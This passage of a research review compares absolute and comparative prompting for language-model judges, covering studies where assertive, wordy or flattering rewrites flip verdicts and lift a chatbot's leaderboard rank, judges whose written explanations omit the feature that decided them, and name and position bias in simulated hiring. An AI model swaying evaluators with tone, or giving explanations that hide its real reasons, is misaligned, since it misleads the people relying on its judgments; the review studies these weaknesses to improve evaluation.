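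In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) found the same structure in the middle layers of two Llama models, where a word's representation also reflects the text around it. Three dimensions explained more than 45% of the variation among 32 axes in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if the axes had been unrelated. The most important dimension ran from good to bad.

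Each axis runs from one antonym to the other by definition, and the prompts made the model choose between them, so a higher probability for "kind" automatically meant a lower one for "cruel". The findings are therefore evidence about links between different pairs of antonyms, not about whether models treat two antonyms as opposites. A model that evaluates AAVE slightly less favourably on one quality may do so on others because the qualities share a good–bad dimension. That dimension exists whether the model sees one tweet or two, so it can more easily explain why a bias spreads across traits than why comparison strengthens it.

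### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Personality questionnaires directly test whether models give opposite answers to opposite questions. To measure a trait such as neuroticism, they combine statements like "I worry about things" with reversed ones like "I keep my cool". Researchers subtract the scores on the reversed statements from 6. A consistent respondent then gets about the same average from both kinds of statement.

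People sometimes agree with statements regardless of their content, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect in surveys. The tendency was much stronger in some early chatbots. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), the average for ordinary statements exceeded the recoded average for reversed ones by 0.6 points for GPT-4 and by 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the average difference for people was close to zero.

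Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item questionnaire to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. They describe an answer as

answer = 3 + k(θ − 3) + b + random error

where θ is the respondent's level of the trait, k is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one, and b is a general tendency towards high or low numbers. If respondents differ mainly in θ, those with high averages on ordinary statements will have low averages on reversed ones. If they differ mainly in b, both averages will rise and fall together.

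Across five personality traits, the correlation between the two averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models. Differences between models therefore came mostly from b, with some models tending to give high numbers and others low ones. This tendency was weaker but still present in the most capable models.

These positive correlations are compatible with the negative ones for politeness and rudeness, because Meyer and colleagues compared models with each other, whereas Kondapally and colleagues compared tweets rated by the same model. Adding half a point to all of a model's scores changes neither r nor the gap between the dialects.

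The equation also suggests a better way to report opposing traits, which is to reverse the negative score and average it with the positive one so that b cancels out. For DeepSeek-V3's determination and laziness scores, this gives a single gap of about 0.47 points, halfway between the separate gaps of 0.03 and 0.90. The average is less affected by how the model uses the scale and doesn't count the same judgment twice. Researchers should still publish both gaps, because the average hides how different they are.

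Recent models still don't answer opposite questions in exactly opposite ways. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to judge the same acts with opposing terms such as "wrong" and "right". When the models had to begin their answers with yes or no, they leaned towards "no". On average, they made a given judgment 22 percentage points less often when the question named it than when the question named its opposite. The relationship between scores on opposing traits may therefore depend on how the prompt asks for them.

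### Warmth and competence

Comparison can also make people trade off two positive traits. In experiments that Charles Judd and colleagues published in 2005, people read about two groups, one of which behaved more competently. They tended to rate that group as less warm, although the descriptions gave them little reason to. Psychologists call this the compensation effect.

The compensation effect shows that comparing two groups can create a difference on a trait even when the information given doesn't support one. But the dialect results don't match this effect. Under compensation, the SAE tweets would have scored higher on competence-related traits such as intelligence and lower on warmer ones such as politeness. Instead, they averaged higher on every positive trait, which looks more like a halo effect. The comparison with the dialect results is loose, since politeness is only part of warmth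 and the models were rating tweets, not groups.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A researcher could test the hypothesis by rating the same tweets in four ways: alone or side by side, and with either all 12 traits in one output or one trait per prompt. Everything else should stay the same, including headings such as "Person 1", and each pair should appear in both orders. The key quantity is

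(side-by-side gap − absolute gap, all traits together) − (side-by-side gap − absolute gap, one trait at a time)

Suppose comparison widens the politeness gap from 0.3 to 0.6 points when the model scores all the traits together. If it widens the gap by the same amount when politeness is the only trait, the difference between the two increases is zero, and the widening does not depend on the other traits. If the gap stays at 0.3 when politeness is the only trait, the widening depends on scoring several traits in one output. Running the one-trait prompts for all 2,019 pairs and 12 traits would take about 97,000 calls per model, before any repetition.

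A positive result would not show that the effect depends on the traits being opposites, because any list of traits might produce it. To test this, the researcher could ask for a rudeness score together with a score for either politeness or a less related trait, such as determination. If the hypothesis is right, the growth should be greater with politeness.

With an open model, the researcher can also insert politeness scores into the output and let the model go on to rate rudeness. For the same two tweets, the inserted scores might be 4 and 4 in one run and 4 and 3 in another. If the gap between the rudeness scores is wider in the second run, the inserted scores caused the change. The researcher can then insert the same scores when the model rates each tweet alone, to test whether comparison strengthens this influence, as the hypothesis requires.

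## Experiments with irrelevant features added to one answer

The dialect experiment changed several features of the text at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by editing an answer to change its tone but not its content, then checking whether the judge's verdict changes. If the judge is told to assess accuracy or instruction-following, the verdict should stay the same.

### Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites

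Tripathi and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers in one of three styles. Assertive rewrites sound confident and authoritative, prolix ones use long sentences and difficult words, and sycophantic ones are extremely polite and flattering. They instructed the model not to change facts or figures and to keep any mistakes.

In one example, a chatbot answers a puzzle about a bus and concludes that 15 people boarded at the terminal, when the correct number is 38. The assertive version of the answer describes the 15 as "indisputable". The prolix version presents it as deduced "upon meticulous examination", and the sycophantic version begins by thanking the user for an interesting problem.

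The researchers used two sets of questions. They built the first, IFEval-TweakSet, from an existing test of how well models follow instructions. Each of its 400 prompts combines a question with three format rules, such as answering in bullet points or avoiding the words "yes" and "no". The judges had to assess only whether an answer obeyed the rules. A simple program can check this, so the correct verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

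The second set, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended questions with answers from six chatbots. No program can check these answers, so the researchers measured changes in the judge's preference instead of its accuracy. They recorded which of two answers the judge preferred, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing one, and asked the judge again. If the rewritten answer won, they counted a flip.

The judges were a small and a large model from each of two open families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. Under absolute prompting, they rated answers from 1 to 7, and the scores were token-weighted. The comparative prompt allowed ties, and the researchers combined the probabilities from both answer orders. The table shows the flip rates on MT-Bench, averaged over the three styles, and the share of ties on IFEval-TweakSet when both answers met every rule.

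| Judge | Flips, absolute | Flips, comparative | Ties, absolute | Ties, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Overall, about 35% of the verdicts flipped in comparisons and 9% under absolute scoring. Larger judges were no more resistant than smaller ones. When two answers followed the format equally well, absolute scoring usually gave the correct result, a tie. In comparisons, the judges almost always named a winner, although the prompt let them declare a tie. They tended to prefer the rewritten answers. Making an answer more assertive worked best on the larger judges, while making it wordier often worked best on the smaller ones.

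The rewrites may also have changed the format, though. One printed example requires the answer to contain more than five words in capitals. The original has 9 and the assertive version has 22. Both pass, but a judge that must decide which answer follows the rule better could reasonably pick the assertive one.

### When the worse answer sounds confident

Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone could make a worse answer win, because a preference between two equally good answers may do little harm. For each prompt, they produced one answer that followed all three format rules and others that broke one, two or three of them. They then made only the rule-breaking answers more assertive and gave the pairs to the two large judges.

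Without the assertive tone, comparisons and absolute scoring both identified the better answer, most reliably when the worse answer broke several rules. Adding the tone sharply reduced accuracy in comparisons, especially when the worse answer broke only one or two rules, but hardly changed accuracy under absolute scoring.

This is the study's best evidence of exaggeration, because a program had established which answer was better. The absolute scores were also fine enough to distinguish an answer that broke one rule from an answer that broke none, so comparing the answers could reveal little more. But a judge can check format rules one by one without seeing a second answer. Criteria such as clarity are harder to judge in isolation, so absolute scoring may have a smaller advantage for them.

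### The leaderboard test

Many leaderboards turn the results of comparisons into Elo ratings, which come from chess and rise with wins and fall with losses. Tripathi and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could climb such a leaderboard by sounding more confident. They ranked the six MT-Bench chatbots, made the answers of the bottom three more assertive, and repeated the ranking. For absolute scoring, they counted the higher of two scores as a win.

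The bottom three models in the comparative ranking, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, all rose considerably. The absolute ranking changed less, but its bottom three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, so the two methods weren't given the same test.

GPT-4's position near the bottom is also strange, because it was the strongest of the six chatbots. This makes the ranking hard to trust, however stable it is. The experiment shows that a confident tone can raise a chatbot's position on a comparative leaderboard, but it does not show that absolute scores would produce a better leaderboard.

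### Does rounding create the ties?

Tripathi and colleagues define a tie as two identical scores and find ties in 85% to 93% of the pairs under absolute scoring. These rates are surprisingly high, because token-weighted scores have many decimal places and two differently worded answers should almost never get the same score. The researchers must have rounded the scores at some point or used the most likely rating, but the paper doesn't describe such a step.

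Rounding could hide a preference for the assertive answers, as it did with the kettle answers. If a judge gave every assertive answer an extra 0.3 points, many of the pairs would still tie after rounding. The average difference between the unrounded scores would show such a preference, but the paper doesn't report it.

Rounding would affect the flip rates too. With whole-number scores, a losing answer with a 5 must gain two points after rewriting to beat a winner with a 6. In a comparison, a small change in the judge's preference is enough if it only slightly preferred the other answer. The 9% and the 35% therefore don't measure how strongly each method responds to tone. Counting how often the unrounded scores change order would be fairer.

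For someone who uses whole-number ratings, rounding does protect against small irrelevant differences, but it also removes small relevant ones. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 gave equal scores to 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it rated the answers separately, but declared ties in only 3.9% of direct comparisons. The reference scores differed in nearly nine out of ten of the pairs with equal scores.

### Would a neutral rewrite also flip verdicts?

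In the MT-Bench experiment, the researchers rewrote the losing answer in three styles, but they report no control in which the same model rewrites it in a neutral tone. We therefore don't know how many verdicts would have flipped from rewording alone.

Some verdicts would probably have changed even without the added feature, because verdicts on close pairs change easily. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested this for JEV, a judge model that gives a probability for its choice, by swapping the order of two statements. The winner changed in 37% of the pairs where that probability was below 50%, and in 11% where it was between 50% and 70%. None of the 12,103 verdicts with a probability above 95% changed.

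Yagubyan's two judges gave a verdict other than their most frequent one in 13.6% of comparisons, even though the answers and instructions stayed the same. Some of this inconsistency could come from the order of the answers, which varied at random, and some from random variation between runs. Tripathi and colleagues limited both effects by combining the two orders and reading the probabilities directly. But Yagubyan also found that rewording the judge's instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

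The problem is worse because the researchers rewrote only the losing answer, so a random change can flip a loss to a win but not a win to a loss. If 40% of the comparisons are close and a neutral rewrite flips 30% of those, neutral rewriting alone would produce a flip rate of 12%, about a third of the 35% observed.

A rewrite may also improve an answer. o3-mini is a much stronger writer than LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B, and its rewrites sometimes add material. For one puzzle, the original answer says only that a runner is in first place, while the assertive version adds a reason, though both answers are wrong. On MT-Bench the judge may consider overall quality, so a preference for clearer or fuller writing isn't necessarily an error.

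Confident, wordy and flattering rewrites are very different, so it is somewhat suspicious that their average flip rates in comparisons were nearly the same (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%). The three styles may happen to be equally persuasive, or much of the effect may come from something the rewrites share, such as being written by o3-mini.

These objections probably don't erase the difference between the methods, and they apply less to the test with worse answers, since rewording an answer doesn't fix a broken format rule. But 35% should be treated as an upper limit on the effect of tone in these comparisons. A better experiment would subtract the flips that a neutral rewrite causes and rewrite the winning answers in some trials.

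### Misleading answers and ordinary ones

Jeong and colleagues used a test called LLMBar instead of adding features themselves. In each of its misleading pairs, one answer does what the user asked and the other looks better but doesn't. For instance, a user asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and plans its path. The other lists uses of AI in medicine, finance and other fields, which is more impressive but isn't what the user wanted.

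LLMBar has 319 misleading pairs of answers. The comparison set is 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human choice.

| Judge | LLMBar, absolute | LLMBar, comparative | MT-Bench, absolute | MT-Bench, comparative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52.35% | 36.05% | 51.55% | 60.65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.05% | 68.03% | 61.72% | 67.20% |
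| GPT-4 | 82.76% | 77.74% | 54.64% | 67.90% |
| GPT-4o | 87.77% | 85.89% | 52.29% | 69.41% |

Every judge did worse with comparisons than with absolute scoring on the misleading pairs, and better on the ordinary ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 36% on LLMBar is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so noise alone can't explain it. The judge must have consistently preferred something about the wrong answers.

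The gap on LLMBar was much smaller for better judges. It was 16 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for GPT-4 and 2 (about six pairs) for GPT-4o. The gap also depended on the prompt. When the researchers reworded GPT-3.5-Turbo's prompts, its gap shrank to 4 points, with 46% accuracy using absolute scores and 42% in comparisons.

Even among the misleading pairs, comparison wasn't always worse. With comparison, GPT-4o-mini lost 15 points on the 134 pairs whose wrong answer responds to a similar but different instruction, but gained 4 points, or two pairs, on the 47 pairs with unhelpful answers written by GPT-4.

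Absolute scoring was at a disadvantage on MT-Bench because the judge gave whole-number ratings from 1 to 5, and equal ratings counted as a tie even if people had preferred one answer. Jeong and colleagues checked whether this explained the gap between the two methods by using token-weighted scores on 358 pairs from RewardBench-Chat, a test without ties. Comparison still did better, by 96.1% to 91.9% for GPT-4o-mini and 93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o, so coarse ratings can't be the only reason for its advantage on ordinary answers.

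Both results fit the earlier idea that comparison makes visible features, such as detail and fluency, easier to assess. Among ordinary answers, the more detailed and fluent one is often better, so attention to these features helps. LLMBar's creators selected pairs in which these features favor the worse answer. Its results therefore show how a judge handles misleading features, but they don't show how often comparison fails in normal use.

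### Noticing a flaw and still choosing the answer

To find out what went wrong, Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers before choosing one. This raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs only from 36% to 40%. They then read its explanations for 100 wrong verdicts. In 64, the judge correctly described the worse answer's flaws but still chose it.

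This suggests that many of the errors came from how the judge weighed the flaws, as in the theory of changed weights, and not from a failure to notice them. The prompt put following the instruction ahead of helpfulness and level of detail, so an answer that ignores the instruction should lose to one that follows it. A judge that mentions the failure but still picks the more engaging answer has given too much weight to a secondary criterion.

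The evidence has limits. Two of the researchers read the explanations themselves, and only those for wrong verdicts. They didn't check how often the judge described the same kind of flaw when it rated an answer alone. They also had to accept LLMBar's labels, some of which are debatable. In one pair, a user wants a witty headline for an article about a study which found that spinach makes people smarter. The headline labelled as better is a question about whether spinach is a new brain food or just another leafy green, but a reader could easily prefer the judge's choice, which stated the finding with a pun.

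A written explanation also may not show what caused a verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of answers, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points. On creative writing, it changed how often Claude 3 Haiku did so by 71 points. Neither model mentioned the dates in its explanations for these verdicts.

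The 64 explanations show that the judge could describe the flaw while comparing, but they don't show why it discounted the flaw. An explanation may leave out the feature that decided the outcome, so asking a judge for its reasons is a poor way to check whether irrelevant features affected the verdict. Changing the feature and seeing whether the verdict changes is much more reliable.

### PRePair: analysing each answer alone first

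If comparison distorts how a judge weighs flaws, it may help to have the judge find them before it sees the other answer. Jeong and colleagues call their version of this idea PRePair. It has three steps:

1. The judge reads the instruction and the first answer, and writes a short analysis of any serious flaws. It gives no score.
2. In a separate prompt, it does the same for the second answer.
3. It then sees the instruction, both answers and both analyses, and picks the better answer.

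The researchers also tested a control in which the judge writes the same two analyses while looking at both answers. If PRePair worked only because it made the judge write more, the control would do equally well. The table gives the accuracy on LLMBar's misleading pairs.

| Judge | Plain comparison | Analyses written with both answers visible | PRePair | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.05% | 37.62% | 54.23% | 52.35% |
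| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.75% | 43.26% | 53.60% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.59% | 61.44% | 70.84% | 61.44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.03% | 68.65% | 78.06% | 78.05% |
| GPT-4 | 77.74% | 78.37% | 80.88% | 82.76% |
| GPT-4o | 85.89% | 86.21% | 86.21% | 87.77% |

PRePair beat plain comparison for every judge, by an average of 11 points. For most judges the control gained little, so PRePair's benefit came mainly from hiding the other answer during the analysis. All three comparative methods end in a forced choice, so having to pick a winner can't explain the differences between them.

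The robot vacuum example shows how analysing answers separately can help. When GPT-3.5-Turbo reasoned about both answers together, it criticized the correct one for lacking variety. When it analysed the other answer alone, it pointed out that the user had asked for an example, not a list. That flaw was just as visible when the answers were analysed together, but the comparison had made breadth seem to be what mattered.

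The gains were smaller for the better judges and almost zero for GPT-4o. PRePair clearly outperformed absolute scoring only for Llama-3.1-8B. Someone who expects misleading answers could get most of the benefit by rating each answer separately.

PRePair makes more sense for a mixture of ordinary and misleading answers. On MT-Bench it kept most or all of the advantage of comparison. Accuracy stayed at about 69% for GPT-4o, but fell from 67.2% to 64.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 67.9% to 65.3% for GPT-4.

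The method takes three model calls to compare a single pair of answers, instead of one. But the judge can reuse its analysis of each answer, so comparing every pair among ten answers takes 55 calls instead of 45. The comparative prompts are also longer because each contains two analyses.

Two of the paper's tables give different accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B in plain comparisons, 48.59% and 61.44%. The lower figure is almost certainly correct. A more detailed table in the appendix lists 48.59% as the accuracy of comparison and 61.44% as that of absolute scoring. The paper also states that PRePair improved accuracy by 24.48% on average. This is the average relative improvement over the six judges, and it can be reproduced only with 48.59%. Using 61.44% gives about 19%.

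### Newer judges

The judges in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, ran a similar test on newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, with both absolute and comparative prompting. Their judges rate recordings of speech, which a researcher can make louder without changing anything else, whereas it is hard to make a text more confident without changing its words in other ways.

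When one of two otherwise identical recordings was 6 decibels louder, all five judges that could compare recordings favoured the louder one, choosing it 58% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. The preference was much weaker when judges scored each recording separately. One judge gave the louder recordings slightly higher scores, another gave both versions exactly the same scores, and neither Gemini model showed a significant difference. Human listeners also preferred the louder version 61% of the time, although volume doesn't indicate the quality of the speech itself.

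The researchers also compared simplified sentences with longer, richer ones that had the same meaning. The judges chose the richer version 71% of the time and people chose it 55% of the time, while separate scores showed no consistent preference. This experiment included the kind of control that the MT-Bench flips lacked. A version of the simpler recording padded with silence to the length of the richer one won 41% of the time against the original, and a version with repeated words won 46%, so the judges weren't just choosing any longer recording.

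Some irrelevant features still affected absolute scores. When actors read the same sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices, the emotion significantly affected the separate scores of four out of five judges. Coarse scales may again have hidden some effects. One specialized judge, UniSRM, gave recordings almost the same score with or without an extra second of silence at each end, but in direct comparisons it chose the version with silence only 7% of the time.

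*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of text answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown headings, bullet points and bold type, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted version minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

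On 30 of the pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges with a strong bias chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. The judges' preference may be partly legitimate, since readers may find formatted text easier to use, but it was stronger than the two people's. Newer judges don't all share the same weaknesses. Llama-3.3-70B and both Gemini models preferred answers with added padding, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones. Soumik used only comparative prompts, so these results show that irrelevant features still affect comparisons, but not whether separate ratings would avoid this effect.

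Absolute scoring also isn't reliably better on material that nobody designed to mislead. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on replies to hateful posts with human labels, and found no significant difference between the two methods. When scoring replies separately, many judges gave every reply the same score, so irrelevant features couldn't affect the scores, but the scores also couldn't distinguish good replies from bad ones. Where scores did vary, absolute scoring could agree better with people. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B's agreement with people on coherence was 0.35 with separate scores and 0.25 in comparisons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

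The older finding that irrelevant features influence judges more in comparisons therefore still looks right, at least for some features and judges, though the size of the effect is much less certain. The results on LLMBar suggest that better judges are harder to mislead, but the flip rates and the preference for markdown show that a larger or newer model isn't necessarily harder to mislead. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so figures such as 35% and 9% shouldn't be applied to them.

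The effect of an irrelevant feature also depends on whether the answers differ in a relevant way. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had five judges, including OpenAI's o3, compare answers to questions with known solutions. When both answers were right or both were wrong, repetitive text had a large effect, moving an answer's chance of winning between 81% and 29%. When only one answer was right, the effect disappeared. This is more encouraging than the experiment with format rules, where judges often preferred an answer with a confident tone to a better one. This may be because a judge can more easily reject a wrong solution than an answer with a missing bullet point.

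## Simulated hiring and selection decisions

To test a judge model for gender bias in hiring, researchers change only the name on a CV. A first name has no bearing on how well someone would do a job, so a fair judge should treat both versions alike.

### Choosing between two CVs

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a male first name and one with a female one, and asked them to pick the more qualified candidate. The test covered 70 professions with ten job descriptions each. Language models had written all the job descriptions and CVs. Each model saw every pair twice, with the names swapped the second time, so men and women had equally good CVs overall and came first equally often.

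The female candidate won 56.9% of about 30,700 comparisons. All 22 models favoured women. Women also won more often in the combined results for each profession, although the difference for carpenters wasn't statistically significant. When Rozado added a line stating each candidate's gender, the women's share rose to 58.9%. When neutral labels replaced the names, with each label used equally often for men and women, the preference disappeared, so the names had caused it.

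A model that ignores names picks the same CV both times, so the woman and the man each win once. For women to win 56.9% of the time, the share of pairs in which the woman won twice must exceed the share in which the man won twice by 13.8 percentage points. The name therefore changed which CV won in at least 13.8% of pairs, or about one in seven.

Rozado also had the models rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. CVs with female names scored slightly higher, with a Cohen's d of 0.09, which is conventionally considered negligible. None of the 22 models individually showed a significant difference.

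That last result is puzzling, because a d of 0.09 would normally be significant with 1,400 pairs of ratings per model, and the published test statistic for all models together fits about that many (30,800 in total). The individual tests may have used less data or another method, so they are weak evidence that any particular model rates men and women equally.

### The two results on one scale

Rozado doesn't convert the win rate and the d to a common scale, but a simple normal model allows a rough conversion. The published figures suggest that d was calculated from paired differences. If the score gaps between the female and male versions of a CV follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.09 means the female version scores higher in Φ(0.09), or 53.6%, of pairs. Conversely, a win rate of 56.9% corresponds to a d of about 0.17. In the table, the d of 0.09 and the win rates of 56.9% and 63.5% come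 from the paper, and the other three figures are conversions.

| Preference | Win rate | Equivalent d |
|---|---|---|
| For women, separate ratings | 53.6% | 0.09 |
| For women, comparisons | 56.9% | 0.17 |
| For the first CV, comparisons | 63.5% | 0.35 |

On this scale, the preference for women is about twice as large in comparisons as in separate ratings, but it is small in both.

The paper calls the preference in comparisons small to medium because Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two proportions, is 0.28:

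h = 2 arcsin √0.569 − 2 arcsin √0.431 = 0.28

The formula compares the women's share with the men's. The two shares always add up to 100%, so this counts the same preference twice. Comparing the women's share with 50% instead gives an h of 0.14, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

The conversion could understate the amplification, because the two formats didn't use the same pairs. The ratings compared two versions of one CV, while the forced choices were between two different CVs. When one CV is clearly better, it wins regardless of the names, which pulls the women's win rate towards 50%. The preference might have been stronger if the two CVs had been identical apart from the names.

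Whole-number ratings could have the opposite effect. Suppose a CV gets one point more with a female name in 12% of pairs, one point less in 8%, and the same rating in the other 80%. This gives a d of 0.09, as in the paper. The female version wins 52% of pairs if each tie counts as half a win. If ties are excluded, it wins 60%, more than in the direct comparisons. Much of the apparent doubling could therefore come from making the models choose when their ratings would have tied.

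How ties are counted can substantially change a win rate in real data. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave models one candidate profile at a time and asked whether to invite the person to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo gave the man and the woman different answers in 2,577 of 48,048 matched pairs, and favoured the man in 1,750 of those. The man's win rate is 51% if each tie counts as half a win and 68% if ties are excluded.

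### The order of the CVs mattered more than the names

The 22 models Rozado tested chose the first CV in 63.5% of comparisons. The preference was significant in 21 of them, while the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, tended to choose the second CV.

Since men and women came first equally often, we can combine the two results to find that a woman won about 70% of the time when her CV came first and 43% when it came second. So a man who came first usually beat a woman who came second, even though the models favoured women overall. Position bias hides very little of the gender preference, since removing it in Thurstone's model raises the women's win rate only from 56.9% to 57.3%.

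Other trivial features also affected the choice. When no names were visible and the man was always "Candidate A" and the woman "Candidate B", Candidate A won 52.3% of the time. Candidates with pronouns such as "she/her" after their names beat those without them 53.0% of the time.

*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that GPT-4 often gave a candidate a probability close to 0 or 1 on prompts that should have given each candidate an even chance. Changing the order of the candidates could change the probabilities markedly.

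The models Rozado tested include GPT-4o and others that newer models have since replaced. Lukassen and colleagues found much less position bias in models from 2026, so the order of CVs probably affects current models' choices less.

### Two people and two roles

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, used comparisons to look for biases that standard tests miss. GPT-4 did well on those tests. For example, it chose "not enough info" for 98% of the questions that didn't contain enough information to answer. But people who sincerely support equality can still make biased decisions, and psychologists have found that choosing between two candidates reveals this better than evaluating each one separately. Bai and colleagues expected the same of language models.

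The tests cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In one test, the model writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, who will lead two workshops, one about weddings and one about management, and then decides who should lead each workshop. In another, it recommends a Black candidate and a White candidate for two jobs, executive and secretary.

The eight models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family. On average, their decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. The published test statistic implies that about 61% of the decisions disadvantaged the marginalized group, compared with the 50% expected without bias. Across all the tests, the models refused to decide in about 20% of cases.

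These decisions are zero-sum by design, so if Ben gets the management workshop, Julia has to get the wedding one. Even if a model would rate both people as well suited to both workshops, its answer can't show this. As in any forced choice, a slight preference for Ben in management can then decide nearly every assignment.

The paper directly compares relative and absolute decisions, but only for GPT-4. GPT-4 wrote a profile of one person and answered yes or no to a single question about an assignment, such as whether Ben should lead the workshop about home life. The table shows how often it said yes, averaged over the 21 stereotypes.

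| Person | Unfavourable assignment | Favourable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the marginalized group | 85% | 97% |
| Other person | 59% | 93% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that relative decisions reveal more bias than yes-or-no decisions. The yes-or-no answers still show a lot of bias, since GPT-4 approved unfavourable assignments 26 percentage points more often for members of marginalized groups. Their supporting information breaks this gap down by stereotype. On disability, GPT-4 always approved the unfavourable assignment for the disabled person and never for the other person. On gender and careers, it approved the home workshop for Julia every time and for Ben 69% of the time, but approved the career workshop almost equally often for both (94% and 100%).

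The test also doesn't isolate the effect of comparison. The printed absolute prompt begins with a word game in which GPT-4 assigns words such as "salary" and "wedding" to either Ben or Julia, so the model has already compared the two before it answers about one of them. The answer format changed as well, from dividing two roles between two people to saying yes or no. A better test would show both people and let the model approve either, both or neither for each workshop.

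Bai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that training may be one reason comparisons show more bias. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, which may have amplified biases that affect comparisons.

### Scores and rankings of the same résumés

Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025), *FAIRE*, found that the group with the higher separate scores often didn't win the comparisons, which suggests that comparison doesn't simply amplify existing preferences. They altered real résumés to suggest a race or gender, for example by changing the name or adding work with a particular group of students. Five models scored each résumé from 1 to 5 on several criteria. The models also ranked sets of five résumés, one from each of five racial groups, and pairs with one man and one woman.

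GPT-4o-mini gave the five racial groups almost equal average scores, from 4.38 to 4.43. Its average ranks, where 1 is best, ran from 1.7 for Black candidates to 4.3 for Native American candidates. Native American candidates ranked last even though they had tied for the highest average score, so ranking did not simply amplify the differences in scores.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also reversed its preference. When it scored résumés separately, those with female names averaged about 0.06 points higher than those with male names, but when it compared pairs, it ranked the man first in 89% of them. A change in how much weight the model gives each attribute could explain the reversal, and so could a flaw in the experiment. Less noise or uniform contrast can't turn a small preference for women into a large one for men.

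*FAIRE*'s ranking results are quite likely flawed. Rozado also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that it favoured women in comparisons, as every other model did. *FAIRE*'s description of its ranking method doesn't mention varying the order of the résumés, and if the man always came first, position bias could explain the 89%. The paper also contains errors. GPT-4o's average ranks for men and women are listed as 1.50 and 1.15, but they should add up to 3. The scores for gendered names are identical for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in all ten professions, so one set is probably a copy of the other. *FAIRE*'s results are a reason to check scores and rankings separately, but they are weak evidence that comparison reverses preferences.

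A larger study, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), found hardly any difference in the size of the bias between comparisons and separate scores. The researchers tested 18 models on résumés without names. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and added a section with languages, hobbies and other activities that suggested one of four ethnic groups and a gender. The models compared each of these résumés with a neutral version without the added section, in both orders, and could declare a tie. The models also scored every résumé separately from 1 to 100.

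When the models gave no explanation, the win rates of the most and least successful groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When the models scored résumés separately, the researchers counted how often each group had a résumé with the highest score for a job, and these rates differed by 6.3 points. Allowing ties and using a 100-point scale may both have helped make the two formats' results more similar.

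However, the two measures aren't equivalent. A résumé that scores 89 when another scores 90 loses the top place, as it would in a forced choice, even though the scores differ by only one point. An employer who interviews only the top scorers would also turn separate ratings into a competition.

In both formats, résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers did best. The effect of gender was less consistent. When résumés were scored separately, those with male markers ranked higher in all four ethnic groups. When they were compared, male markers ranked higher only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates, and female markers ranked higher among Indian and Malay candidates. Some of the markers may also be relevant to a job. For example, a robotics club, used as a male marker, could suggest technical skill, unlike a first name.

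### Clear bias in separate ratings

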